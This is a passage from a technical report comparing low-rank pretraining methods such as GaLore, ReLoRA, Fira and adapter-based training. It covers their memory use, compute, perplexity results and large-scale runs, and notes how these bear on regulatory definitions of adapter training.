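GaLore:              mn + mr + 2nr
LoRA:                mn + 3mr + 3nr
Full-rank with Adam: 3mn
```

LoRA's figure is higher because it stores two adapter matrices and two averages for each of them. All three formulas leave out gradients and intermediate results. The table applies the formulas to the example matrix at rank 1,024.

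| Numbers stored, in millions | Weights | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank training with Adam | 16.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 16.8 | 25.2 | 41.9 |
| GaLore, rank 1,024 | 16.8 | 12.6 | 29.4 |

Of the 12.6 million numbers GaLore stores, 4.2 million are for P and 8.4 million are for the averages. The saving shrinks as the rank rises and disappears at two thirds of full rank, about 2,730 here, where P and the averages take as much memory as Adam's usual state. Storing the averages in one byte per number and updating layer by layer reduce memory further. Using both, Zhao and colleagues measured 22.0 GB for a seven-billion-parameter model and a very small batch, just within the 24 GB of an RTX 4090.

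### No adapter and no frozen base

GaLore differs from ReLoRA in ways that matter for any legal definition of adapter training. It freezes no base matrix and never adds an adapter to the model. Only the optimizer uses the projection matrix P, which a developer can delete when training ends. Each update to a weight matrix has a rank of at most 1,024, but every step changes the full set of weights. GaLore also needs no full-rank warm start.

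At full rank and without Adam, GaLore is identical to ordinary training. The projection matrix P is then square, and PPᵀ is the identity matrix, which leaves the gradient G unchanged.

```
P(PᵀG) = (PPᵀ)G = G
```

An adapter has no such limit. Zhao and colleagues note that training its matrices B and A together follows a very different path from ordinary training, even when the product BA can reach full rank.

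Adam breaks the equality because it rescales each number separately, and P changes the numbers it rescales. If two weights have gradient (3, 1), Adam's first step moves both by about the same amount, (1, 1) times the learning rate. Along the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the same gradient has coordinates 2.83 and 1.41. Adam again makes both steps about equal, but mapping the result back to the original weights gives (1.41, 0) times the learning rate, which moves only the first weight.

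Ranganath's survey places GaLore among optimizers that update a model's own parameters, and mostly excludes adapters. But GaLore's computation can also be written as an adapter, as Loeschcke et al. proved for LoQT. He et al. derive the same result and describe a full implementation, which they call ReLoRA-like.

A developer might choose either version for ordinary engineering reasons. He and colleagues calculate that, with a momentum optimizer, the adapter version needs slightly more memory but less arithmetic when batches are small. For the example matrix, the two versions need the same amount of arithmetic at about 8,200 tokens per batch. A rule based on whether a run "uses an adapter" could therefore treat two programs differently even though they compute the same weights.

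### Fira: restoring what the projection discards

Compression throws away every part of the gradient outside the chosen directions. *OmniOpt* (2026), a survey and benchmark of optimizers, warns that this can cost a model high-rank information if the rank is too small, the refreshes are too rare or the directions miss a change in the gradient. Chen and colleagues designed Fira to put the missing part back. They split the gradient in two:

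```
G = PR + (G − PR)
```

GaLore updates the weights using only the part of the gradient that lies in its low-rank subspace and drops the rest. Adding the dropped part back unchanged made almost no difference, because Adam had no averages for it and so could not rescale it like the rest of the update. Storing those averages would use up the memory GaLore saves.

Fira estimates the rescaling instead. For each column of the matrix, it measures how much Adam enlarged or shrank the compressed gradient and applies the same factor to the discarded part of that column.

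```
φ = size of Adam's output N ÷ size of R        (for each column)
S = φ × (G − PR)
W ← W − η × α × (PN + S)
```

If Adam turned a column of R with length 0.02 into an update with length 3, φ would be 150, and Fira would multiply the discarded part of the column by 150. Chen and colleagues justify this with an experiment in which they ranked a model's weight matrices by average scaling factor and found almost the same order at low rank as at full rank. On a 60-million-parameter model, the scaling lowered perplexity from 37.06 to 31.06.

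Fira also limits how fast S can grow. If the size of S rises by more than 1% in one step, Fira scales the increase back to 1%, so S needs about 70 steps to double. This prevents sudden jumps in the loss and requires storing only one extra number per matrix.

Fira keeps Adam's state low-rank and as small as GaLore's, but its weight updates are not low-rank, because S contains the directions that P leaves out. A rule that defined light-touch training by the rank of each weight update would treat GaLore and Fira differently, although they use nearly the same memory.

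### Q-GaLore, GaLore 2 and cheaper refreshes

Zhao and colleagues called the overhead of the decompositions negligible (less than 10%) compared with other ways of saving memory, such as moving data off the graphics card. Later researchers found it a serious obstacle. Zhang and colleagues measured about 10 minutes per refresh for a seven-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia RTX A6000, and *GaLore 2* reports up to 20 minutes. At 10 minutes each, refreshes every 200 steps would add 125 hours to a run of 150,000 steps.

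Q-GaLore reduces the number of refreshes by doubling a layer's refresh interval when its recent projection matrices are similar enough, with a cosine similarity of at least 40% in the example setting. Layers whose matrices keep changing stay on the original schedule. In a 130-million-parameter model, this removed more than 60% of the decompositions with little loss of quality. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would save over 32 hours for the larger model, assuming 300 refreshes in 150,000 steps.

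Q-GaLore also stores P in four bits per number and the weights in eight. Rounding to eight bits would normally erase small weight updates, so Q-GaLore rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. For example, 3.2 becomes 3 with a probability of 80% and 4 with a probability of 20%, which keeps the average at 3.2. Small changes can then accumulate over many steps without a high-precision copy of the weights. Memory falls to about 15 GB for the seven-billion-parameter model, but converting between number formats slows training by about 15% compared with GaLore.

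*GaLore 2* still refreshes the subspace at a fixed interval, now 500 steps, but makes each refresh faster with a randomized algorithm that finds only the leading directions of the gradient. The algorithm was 15 times faster than the full decomposition and matched its results. In *Lotus*, Miao, Bao and Zhang (2026) use a randomized projection and change the subspace when a test shows that the gradient has moved far enough. Other successors, which *MoARa* (2026) reviews, track the subspace continuously instead of decomposing the gradient periodically, or adjust Adam's averages whenever the subspace moves.

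*GaLore 2* also adapts the method to large clusters. It works with Fully Sharded Data Parallel, a standard PyTorch system that divides a model's weights, gradients and optimizer state among many processors. After the processors combine their gradients for a layer, GaLore immediately updates that layer and discards the gradient. The system copies the results of each decomposition to every processor. The original GaLore mainly served to fit a model onto one consumer card, but these changes let its developers run it on 256 data-centre processors for up to 500 billion training tokens.

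## Controlled comparisons with ordinary pretraining

To test whether a low-rank method works, researchers train the same model twice on the same amount of text, once with the method and once with full-rank training. They then compare the perplexity of the two models on text that neither has seen. Lialin and colleagues did this for ReLoRA in 2023, and Zhao and colleagues for GaLore in 2024. Both teams used C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, without repeating any text within a training run.

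The largest ReLoRA model had 1.3 billion parameters and the largest GaLore model had seven billion, while today's leading models have more than a trillion, according to Thinking Machines. These early experiments still matter because later teams reused their model designs, settings and baselines.

### ReLoRA in 2023

Lialin and colleagues trained models of five sizes, each on at least as much text as recommended under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 estimate of the best balance between model size and data. The table gives the final perplexities (M is million, B is billion).

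| | 60M | 130M | 250M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 1.2B | 2.6B | 6.8B | 6.8B | 23.1B |
| Full-rank training | 33.81 | 23.65 | 22.39 | 18.66 | 16.83 |
| ReLoRA with warm start | 34.46 | 25.04 | 22.48 | 19.32 | 17.27 |
| Single adapter with warm start | 34.73 | 25.46 | 22.86 | 19.73 | 18.23 |
| Single adapter from random weights | 47.44 | 34.17 | 36.60 | 57.11 | – |
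| Smaller full-rank model | 36.52 | 27.30 | 25.43 | 23.65 | 21.73 |
| ReLoRA's excess over full-rank | 1.9% | 5.9% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

The smaller full-rank model is a control. ReLoRA trains only some of a model's parameters at any one time, so a developer could instead train a smaller model with that many parameters and skip the adapters. At the largest size, the control had 250 million parameters, as many as ReLoRA was training, and its perplexity was 21.73, compared with 17.27 for ReLoRA. Freezing most of a large model and training adapters on it therefore worked much better than training a small model in full.

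ReLoRA performed worse than full-rank training at every model size. Lialin and colleagues argue that it becomes more efficient as models grow. That may be true of memory and speed, but the quality gap in the last row rises and falls without a clear trend.

A 0.44 gap in perplexity is easier to interpret when converted into the amount of ordinary training that would produce the same model. At 1.3 billion parameters, the full-rank run reached a perplexity of 17.00 after 20,000 steps and 15.7 billion tokens. ReLoRA was still at 17.27 after about 30,000 steps and 23.1 billion tokens, and the first 10,000 of those steps were full-rank. By this measure, the whole ReLoRA run achieved less than ordinary training did in two thirds as many steps.

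The gap mattered less when the team fine-tuned two of the 350-million-parameter models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The model pretrained with ReLoRA averaged 73.1, the one pretrained in the ordinary way averaged 73.5, and a model with no pretraining averaged 54.7. The scores were low for GLUE because the team had pretrained on roughly a twentieth of the data used for well-known models such as BERT.

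### How much of the result comes from the warm start

The ablation at 130 million parameters is the most informative experiment in the ReLoRA paper because it separates the adapters' contribution from that of the earlier full-rank training.

| Recipe | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Single adapter from random weights | 34.17 |
| Adapters with restarts only | 34.25 |
| Restarts and the jagged learning rate | 34.29 |
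| Restarts and optimizer resets | diverged |
| Restarts, optimizer resets and the jagged learning rate | 29.77 |
| Warm start with nothing after it | 27.03 |
| Warm start, then a single adapter | 25.46 |
| Warm start, then the full ReLoRA recipe | 25.04 |
| Full-rank training throughout | 23.65 |

Most of the gain comes from the warm start. The full recipe improves on a single adapter by 9.13 points, and a warm start followed by one ordinary adapter, trained without merges or restarts, gives 8.71 of those points. The restarts, resets and learning-rate schedule add 4.40 points without a warm start but only 0.42 with one.

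The adapters improved the network, but less than full-rank training did. After the warm start, about a quarter of the way through training, the network's perplexity was 27.03, already better than the smaller control model's final 27.30. Continuing with full-rank training lowered perplexity by a further 3.38 points, while ReLoRA lowered it by 1.99 and a single adapter by 1.57. Over the same steps, ReLoRA therefore made about 59% of the progress that ordinary training made, and a single adapter made 46%.

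Merging helped more in the largest model. At 1.3 billion parameters, a single adapter after the warm start trailed ReLoRA by 0.56 at step 15,000 and by 0.96 at step 30,000. This fits the argument that merging lets the adapters reach more directions.

A shorter warm start gave worse perplexity at this size too. Perplexity at step 15,000 was 19.16 when the team switched to adapters after 5,000 full-rank steps and 17.94 when they switched after 10,000. The comparison is rough because the two runs may have differed in other settings, but a fourfold increase in adapter rank made up only 0.16 of the difference.

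An adapter exemption wouldn't cover the warm start, which was the most valuable part of the recipe in the ablation. This limits the exemption less if the developer begins with somebody else's finished model, because that model's earlier pretraining can replace the warm start. Lialin and colleagues listed continued pretraining of existing large models as future work and didn't test it.

In the ReLoRA paper, the method did not improve ordinary fine-tuning. On GLUE, Google's T5-base model averaged 85.2 when fine-tuned with a single adapter and 84.6 with ReLoRA. The larger T5 model averaged 88.0 and 87.5. Repeated merging helped in pretraining, where one adapter has too little capacity, but not in short jobs that one adapter can handle.

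### What ReLoRA saved

At 1.3 billion parameters, ReLoRA training took 440 Nvidia A100 processor-hours, 56 fewer than full-rank training, which implies a full-rank figure of 496. These figures seem to leave out the warm start. On eight A100s, the complete ReLoRA run took 86 hours (688 processor-hours) and the full-rank run took 93.5 (748 processor-hours), and 496 is about two thirds of 748. ReLoRA therefore saved about 11% of processor time in the adapter phase and 8% over the whole run.

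Part of the speed-up came from lower memory use. With equal batches, ReLoRA needed 22.3 GB per processor, compared with 27.8 GB for ordinary training, which let the team process twice as much text at once. The gains were larger on cheaper hardware. After the warm start, ReLoRA processed 15% more examples per second than ordinary training on the eight A100s, 48% more on six A6000 workstation cards and 102% more on two RTX 3090 consumer cards. Lialin and colleagues attribute the difference to memory speed, because training fewer parameters moves less data in and out of memory.

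ReLoRA saves no time on data-centre processors once model quality is taken into account. By step 20,000, the full-rank run had reached a lower perplexity than ReLoRA's final one, which would have taken roughly 62 of its 93.5 hours. A developer with enough A100s therefore had no reason to choose ReLoRA for speed. It helped people whose hardware had too little memory, or memory that was too slow.

### GaLore in 2024

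Zhao and colleagues followed the ReLoRA set-up, with the same kind of model and the same dataset. They tried up to five learning rates for each method and reported the best result. GaLore's rank was between a quarter and a third of the matrix width.

| | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 1.1B | 2.2B | 6.4B | 13.1B |
| Full-rank training | 34.06 | 25.08 | 18.80 | 15.56 |
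| GaLore | 34.88 | 25.36 | 18.95 | 15.64 |
| ReLoRA without warm start | 37.04 | 29.37 | 29.08 | 18.33 |
| Single adapter from random weights | 34.99 | 33.92 | 25.58 | 19.21 |
| Factored weights (W = BA, no frozen matrix) | 78.18 | 45.51 | 37.41 | 142.53 |
| GaLore's excess over full-rank | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

GaLore came close to full-rank training at every size, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. At one billion parameters, raising the rank from 512 to 1,024 put GaLore slightly ahead.

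In the largest test, Zhao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GaLore at rank 1,024 and with ordinary Adam, using 64 A100s for 150,000 steps and 19.7 billion tokens. Both methods stored their running averages in one byte per number. GaLore ended at a perplexity of 14.65 and Adam at 14.61. The researchers ran each method once and had no budget to tune the settings. GaLore was ahead at steps 40,000 and 80,000 and behind at 120,000 and 150,000. This fits the theory of He and colleagues that noise overwhelms the useful gradient directions late in training, but the differences are too small for one pair of runs to confirm it.

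This run also stopped early by the standards of the field. It used about 2.8 tokens per parameter, compared with about 18 for the largest ReLoRA model. The seven-billion-parameter result is therefore weak evidence about the later stages of training, where He and colleagues expect problems. Counting six operations per weight per token, the run took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which by Heim and Koessler's figure is a little over four weeks on one A100 at its rated speed.

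#### Memory, speed and extra steps

For the one-billion-parameter model, GaLore reduced the memory for weights and optimizer state from 7.80 GB to 4.38 GB, while ReLoRA needed 6.17 GB. For the seven-billion-parameter model, GaLore cut total training memory by 63% compared with standard Adam and by 52% compared with 8-bit Adam.

Much of that saving comes from layer-by-layer updates, which ordinary Adam can also use, rather than from the projection. Zhao and colleagues attribute 13.5 GB of the 24.5 GB difference between GaLore and one-byte Adam to these updates and 9.6 GB to compressing the gradient. When both methods used layer-by-layer updates on the one-billion-parameter model, Adam needed 6.93 GB and GaLore 5.63 GB, a saving of 19%.

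GaLore was also slower. With layer-by-layer updates, it processed about 1,020 tokens per second on the one-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,205 for one-byte Adam. Without those updates, the speeds were 1,109 and 1,570. ReLoRA saved a little time and GaLore lost some, so neither greatly reduced the processor-hours needed for pretraining.

In another experiment, on 130-million-parameter models, GaLore reached a lower loss at rank 128 in 80,000 steps than at rank 512 in 20,000 steps. A developer short of memory can therefore use a smaller rank and recover the lost quality by training for longer. In this example, that took four times as many steps and therefore about four times the compute. Because the developer spends more FLOP to reach a given quality, a compute threshold that counts every step would be easier to reach.

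### ReLoRA without its warm start

Zhao and colleagues ran ReLoRA without a warm start so that neither method would get any full-rank steps. GaLore won clearly under that condition, by 15.64 to 18.33 at one billion parameters. The warm start had been the most valuable component in the ReLoRA ablation, so the comparison is a fair test of which method can train a model from random weights with low-rank updates alone, but not of ReLoRA as designed. No experiment in this section compares GaLore with warm-started ReLoRA.

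Weiss and colleagues at the University of Cambridge also left it out in 2025 when they compared ReLoRA with full-rank training at 11 million and 66 million parameters. They trained each model on 41.9 billion tokens of Dolma, an open English dataset. They measured training loss, perplexity on a sample of Paloma (a benchmark covering 546 kinds of English text and code), and accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 pairs a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

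At 11 million parameters, ReLoRA and full-rank training had almost the same loss and perplexity. At 66 million, ReLoRA was noticeably worse, and it trailed by even more on BLiMP. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow from tiny to small, which casts some doubt on the hope that ReLoRA works better in larger models.

The published parameter counts suggest another explanation. ReLoRA trains a model's vocabulary tables in full, and in a very small model those tables are most of the network. Subtracting the adapters from the totals shows that ReLoRA froze about 1.6 million of the smaller model's 11.3 million original weights (14%) and 26 million of the larger model's 64.6 million (40%). Because ReLoRA trained so little of the smaller model through adapters, the ReLoRA and ordinary versions of it were bound to come out alike.

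Rank may have mattered too. The counts fit matrix widths of 96 and 384. Ten cycles at rank 16 can change at most 160 directions in a matrix, enough to cover all 96 in the smaller model but no more than 42% of the 384 in the larger. The widening gap could therefore reflect how much of each model ReLoRA restricted, and how severely, rather than a general effect of model size. Lialin and colleagues had recommended ranks of 64 or 128, and Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that their single configuration may not show the method at its best.

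They also looked for a cause inside the network and found that ReLoRA's early updates had very high condition numbers. A condition number is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest, and a high one means rounding errors can grow. The method itself probably explains some of this, because the smallest singular value of a rank-16 update is zero apart from rounding.

ReLoRA used 14% fewer processor-hours than full-rank training at the smaller size and 12% fewer at the larger. Weiss and colleagues caution that the runs were not equivalent, because the full-rank models trained on 16 processors and the ReLoRA models on four, and their evaluation schedules differed.

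### Five methods side by side

*Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared full-rank training with five low-rank methods at 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. Three of the four researchers also worked on the original ReLoRA paper, so the study is an independent test of GaLore but not of ReLoRA. They used C4, followed the GaLore set-up and again ran ReLoRA without a warm start.

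Besides ReLoRA, GaLore and Fira, the comparison included two methods that build the model itself from smaller pieces, without freezing a base matrix. CoLA replaces each large weight matrix with two thin ones and puts a nonlinear function between them. Because of that function, a developer can't multiply the two into one ordinary matrix, so the finished model remains a different kind of network. SLTrain writes each weight matrix as the sum of a low-rank product and a sparse matrix (one with few nonzero entries), and trains both from the start.

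| Perplexity | 60M | 130M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fira | 31.13 | 23.18 | 17.40 |
| Full-rank training | 34.12 | 25.09 | 19.43 |
| CoLA | 33.47 | 25.79 | 19.58 |
| GaLore | 34.91 | 25.62 | 19.87 |
| SLTrain | 35.71 | 26.48 | 20.64 |
| ReLoRA without warm start | 42.76 | 35.88 | 29.99 |

GaLore again finished just behind full-rank training. CoLA and SLTrain did far better than the plain factored model in the GaLore paper, which scored 37.41 at 350 million parameters. CoLA's nonlinear function and SLTrain's sparse part therefore seem to recover most of the performance that simple factorization loses. ReLoRA was the worst of the five by a wide margin.

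Fira beat full-rank training at every size, and its 31.13 at 60 million parameters is close to the 31.06 Chen and colleagues published. Fira's rescaling may be a better optimizer than Adam in this setting. The full-rank baseline may also be weaker than it could be, in which case matching it would be a modest achievement for the other methods.

#### Do equal scores mean equal models?

Shivagunde and colleagues then asked whether models with similar perplexity had learned similar things. They compared the models on 16 measures, covering the loss around each solution, the loss between solutions, the singular values of the weights and updates, and the internal activations. To measure the loss between solutions, they averaged two models' weights in varying proportions and recorded the loss of each mixture.

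```
barrier = highest loss on the path − average loss of the two models
```

A barrier near zero means the two models lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. The barriers between different methods ranged from about 2 to 8 and grew during training. The full-rank model with a perplexity of 19.43 has a loss of about 3, so with barriers this large, blending two working models produces one that barely works. Shivagunde and colleagues infer that each method settles in its own basin. However, they ran each method only once and did not report the barrier between two full-rank models trained from different random starts, so some of the separation could come from ordinary variation between runs.

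The other measures don't agree on which method most resembles full-rank training. GaLore matched the singular values of full-rank updates most closely. ReLoRA had the closest activations on average, even though it was by far the worst at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. The paper's abstract, however, describes GaLore's activations as the closest. ReLoRA's solutions were also one to two orders of magnitude sharper than the others, meaning that small random changes to the weights raised the loss far more.

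The team also tested the finished models on 11 language tasks with no further training. Across 90 checkpoints, validation loss (the logarithm of perplexity) predicted average task scores well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.87 on model sizes or methods held out of the fit. Adding eight of the internal measures raised the correlations to about 0.90 to 0.91. The team chose those eight because each pointed in the same direction at all three model sizes, but they made that choice using the same checkpoints as the test, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

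Rankings on individual tasks sometimes reversed the perplexity ranking. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, CoLA scored 55.5 at 350 million parameters, while full-rank training scored 45.4 and GaLore 41.2. On the logic tasks, every model scored near the 25% expected from guessing, so those rankings mean little. Models this small can't do much, so downstream tests of them give only limited evidence about larger models.

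### What one run can show

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In training, it determines the initial weights and often the order of the text, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different perplexities. Shivagunde and colleagues criticise the whole field, including the ReLoRA and GaLore papers, for ranking methods on one run each. Their own study and that of Weiss and colleagues have the same limitation.

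Statistical tests on the evaluation data can't show whether another seed would have changed the models. Weiss and colleagues found ReLoRA's deficit on BLiMP significant at the 10⁻¹⁰ level, but that test only accounts for chance in which sentence pairs the benchmark contains. This matters for their 11-million-parameter full-rank model, whose perplexity departed from the expected trend, perhaps because it settled on a poor solution. That may have made ReLoRA look better by comparison.

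The table shows results for the same methods at the same model sizes from the 2023 ReLoRA paper, the 2024 GaLore paper and the 2026 five-method study. Comparing them gives a rough idea of how much results vary between papers.

| Perplexity | 130M, 2023 | 130M, 2024 | 130M, 2026 | 350M, 2023 | 350M, 2024 | 350M, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank training | 23.65 | 25.08 | 25.09 | 18.66 | 18.80 | 19.43 |
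| GaLore | – | 25.36 | 25.62 | – | 18.95 | 19.87 |
| ReLoRA without warm start | 29.77 | 29.37 | 35.88 | – | 29.08 | 29.99 |
| Single adapter from random weights | 34.17 | 33.92 | – | 57.11 | 25.58 | – |

These differences come from settings as well as seeds, since the 2023 runs used a lower adapter rank and other batch sizes. A single adapter at 350 million parameters scored 57.11 in one paper and 25.58 in the next, a gap that reflects tuning more than adapters themselves. The 2026 study followed the 2024 set-up, yet its full-rank result at 350 million parameters was 0.63 points worse, four times the gap between GaLore and full-rank training that the GaLore paper reported at that size. Its ReLoRA result at 130 million was 6.5 points worse, and neither paper explains why.

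This much variation can't explain the large gaps. In all three papers, ReLoRA without a warm start trailed full-rank training by at least 4 points at 130 million parameters and about 10 at 350 million. The 0.04 difference at seven billion parameters is too small to show whether GaLore is worse than Adam or equal to it.

GaLore at its standard rank finished slightly behind full-rank training in all eight of these comparisons, and ReLoRA with a warm start finished behind in all five of its comparisons. The gaps are small, but because they are so consistent, both methods probably do reduce quality slightly at these sizes. Measuring that reduction properly wouldn't be expensive, because every pretraining run in the 2026 study fits on a single workstation graphics card. A few repeat runs at 60 million parameters would show how much perplexity varies with the seed alone.

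## Reports from the largest low-rank pretraining runs

The controlled comparisons go up to seven billion parameters and about 20 billion training tokens. Two later reports describe larger runs. A team at Meta trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 25 times as much text, and a developer in Bengaluru used adapters for the last stage of training a 120-billion-parameter model. Other researchers have pretrained a model by training adapters on several machines in parallel.

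### GaLore 2's run on 500 billion tokens

The first seven-billion-parameter GaLore run stopped at about 2.8 tokens per parameter, too early to show whether the method falls behind late in training. *GaLore 2*, from Meta's FAIR laboratory and the PyTorch project, trained Llama 7B from random weights on 500 billion tokens, or about 71 per parameter. For comparison, it also trained the same model with full-rank Adam, storing Adam's averages in one byte per number.

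The run used 256 Nvidia H100 processors in 32 machines, with about a million tokens in each batch. GaLore ran at rank 1,024, a quarter of the model's width, and recomputed its projection every 500 steps. The run would have taken roughly 477,000 steps, with about 950 recomputations. At up to 20 minutes each, the original decompositions could have added 13 days, while the faster randomized algorithm would need about 21 hours in total.

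GaLore trailed Adam slightly on unseen text for the first 150 billion tokens and overtook it at around 200 billion. Adam briefly regained the lead at around 380 billion, and by the end the two losses were about the same. With only one run of each method, these changes of lead may be due to chance. He and colleagues' counterexample raised the concern that GaLore would fall steadily behind as training went on, but it did not. This is the best evidence so far that GaLore can match ordinary training over a long run.

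The team also gave both models a set of standard tests. The table shows four of the results, with the score expected from guessing.

| Share of answers correct | GaLore | Adam | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday scenes) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.52 | 0.54 | about 0.25 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

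The two models' scores are close, but neither model had learned enough for MMLU to reveal a difference, and WinoGrande is nearly as uninformative. The results rule out a large loss of ability from GaLore at this level of skill, but they don't show whether a gap would appear in a model that had learned much more.

GaLore saved little memory on data-centre hardware. When the team split an eight-billion-parameter model between two processors and trained on 2,048-token sequences, GaLore needed 72.8 GB per processor, 6% less than AdamW's 77.6 GB. At 4,096 tokens GaLore needed 77.5 GB, and the team gives no AdamW figure, presumably because the run didn't fit on an 80 GB card. Most of the memory here evidently went to things GaLore doesn't compress, so a developer with a cluster has much less reason to adopt the method than someone with a single consumer card.

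### LightningLM, a 120-billion-parameter model trained on one machine

In *Reversible Foundations*, Rohan Shravan of the School of AI in Bengaluru describes LightningLM, a family of four models that Shravan trained on single machines with eight processors each. The largest is a mixture of experts. Each of its 20 layers holds 460 sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks 12 of them for each token. As a result, the model uses only 5.9 billion of its 118.7 billion parameters, about 5%, to process each token.

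The experts hold more than 100 billion of those parameters. Adam's two averages for them would take about 800 GB at four bytes per number, far more memory than one machine would have free. Shravan froze the expert weights, stored each one in eight bits and attached a rank-16 adapter to every expert matrix. Each matrix has 4,096 × 1,024 entries, about 4.2 million, while its adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920. With three matrices per expert, the adapters total 2.26 billion numbers, and Adam's averages for them take about 18 GB.

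#### Where the model's knowledge came from

Shravan started the 120B model from the trained weights of a smaller model, not from random weights. The family began with an ordinary 1.8-billion-parameter model, and each larger model reused the weights of the one before.

```
1.8B → 5B     copy parts of the feed-forward layers into 20 experts per layer
5B   → 9B     repeat trained layers to go from 8 layers to 20
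9B   → 120B   copy each expert 23 times, resetting a random half of each
              copy's internal positions so that the copies differ
```

Only the last model used adapters. Shravan trained the other three in the ordinary way, and they account for about 90% of the family's compute, judging by the published step counts and batch sizes. They served the same purpose as the warm start in ReLoRA.

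The released model's adapter stage ran for 5,161 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 2.7 billion tokens, which takes under two days at the published speed. Only the first 2,909 steps were pretraining. The rest were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which Shravan used question-and-answer data and computed the loss only on the answers.

This change makes the headline loss of 1.78 hard to interpret. The 120B model's loss started at about 2.55 and was about 2.40 when pretraining ended. The largest drop came when Shravan switched to question-and-answer data and also changed how the loss was counted. The 9B model had finished at 2.05 on a different and probably easier mixture of text. These training losses don't show that the 120B model predicts text better than the 9B model it grew from. Losses on unseen text would be a fairer guide, but Shravan quotes them only for the three smaller models.

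The adapters also couldn't change the experts much. Shravan merged them only once, when preparing the model for release, so the change to any expert matrix has a rank of at most 16 out of a possible 1,024. Shravan trained one long-lived set of adapters on top of a model that ordinary training had already built, so LightningLM doesn't show that a series of adapters can produce a model of this size.

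#### Merging failed at 120 billion parameters

Shravan had planned to merge the adapters periodically, as ReLoRA does, because this had worked in experiments below one billion parameters. At 120 billion, training with merges diverged, and none of the attempted fixes helped. Shravan abandoned merging and restarted, losing considerable time and compute.

According to logs from the early attempts, when the software merged every ten steps, the average size of the adapters rose from 0.21 to 5.0 over 260 steps. The frozen base's share of the effective weights fell from 98.8% to 83.7%. The merges were updating the model as intended, but the process did not stay stable.

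The cause is uncertain. Shravan suggests that the weights needed to change in more directions between merges than a rank-16 adapter could represent. The merge schedule may also be to blame. Merging every ten steps, rather than every 2,000 to 5,000 as Lialin and colleagues recommend, leaves a new adapter and its Adam averages almost no time to settle. The eight-bit storage may have contributed too, because rounding at each merge can erase small updates. The failure shows that a recipe that works for small models may not work for large ones. It is weaker evidence against ReLoRA itself, because Shravan's logged attempt differed so much from the published method.

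#### The expert weights are not low-rank

Shravan at first justified the adapters with the common argument that trained networks have low-rank weights, so low-rank updates should lose little. To check this, Shravan counted how many singular directions in each matrix of the finished 9B model are needed to capture 90% of its spectral energy (usually defined as the sum of its squared singular values). If a matrix has a low effective rank, a small share of its directions is enough.

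The projection in the embedding layer needed 21% of its directions, the attention matrices 55% and the routed experts 74%. The experts, which carried the adapters, were the least low-rank part of the model. For a matrix with 1,024 possible directions, 74% is about 760, compared with the adapter's 16. Shravan concludes that the experts were the right place for adapters because they held most of the parameters, not because of their rank.

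This measurement undermines the claim that the weights are low-rank. It doesn't undermine LoRA's original hypothesis, which was about the *change* in weights that a new task requires. Comparing the model before and after an equivalent stretch of full-rank training would test that hypothesis, but such a run wouldn't fit on Shravan's machine.

#### What one report without benchmarks can establish

Shravan gives no benchmark scores and no matched run without adapters, but the report can show that the setup works mechanically. One machine with eight processors held the model and processed about 17,000 tokens per second, and the training loss fell. Without this result, a regulator might assume that training a model with more than 100 billion parameters requires a cluster.

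The report can't establish how good the model is or what the adapter stage added. Shravan says much the same, and grades each claim by the records behind it, from released code down to memory alone. The evidence that merging worked in smaller models is thin, since the report describes those experiments only in general terms. The weights and training code are public, so another group could benchmark the 9B and 120B models to find out whether the last stage improved anything.

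### Training adapters in parallel on separate machines

ReLoRA trains its adapters one after another. In *Training Neural Networks from Scratch with Parallel Low-Rank Adapters* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed LoRA-the-Explorer, which trains several at once. *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (2025) treats this method as an extension of ReLoRA to many machines.

```
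1. Give every machine the same base weights W and its own adapter.
2. Let each machine train its adapter alone for a small number of steps.
3. Average the adapters across the machines.
4. Merge the average into W.
5. Reset the adapters and return to step 2.
```

The machines need to communicate only at step 3, when they send adapters. At rank 128, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is one sixteenth the size of the matrix. This suits machines with slow connections, such as processors in different data centres, where a system like Fully Sharded Data Parallel would spend too long moving data. Between merges, each machine does what looks like a short adapter fine-tune of a shared model.

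Parallel training can also add rank faster, because if K machines average the products of their adapters, the merged change is a sum of K low-rank matrices.

```
W ← W + (1/K) × (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₖAₖ)
```

The sum of rank-r updates from K machines can have rank as high as K × r. Eight machines with rank-128 adapters could reach 1,024 directions in one round, but only if they explore different directions. ReLoRA would need eight cycles to reach as many.

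*On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* describes a simpler option, in which all the machines use the same random matrix P as the frozen half of their adapters. The average of the adapters is then P times the average of the trained halves, so each round adds at most r directions, and a new P in the next round can add others. The machines need to exchange only the trained halves. The paper also reports a distributed pretraining experiment that varies the adapter rank and the number of machines, and it notes that developers have scaled distributed training across separate workers to models with 10 billion parameters. That larger run did not use adapters.

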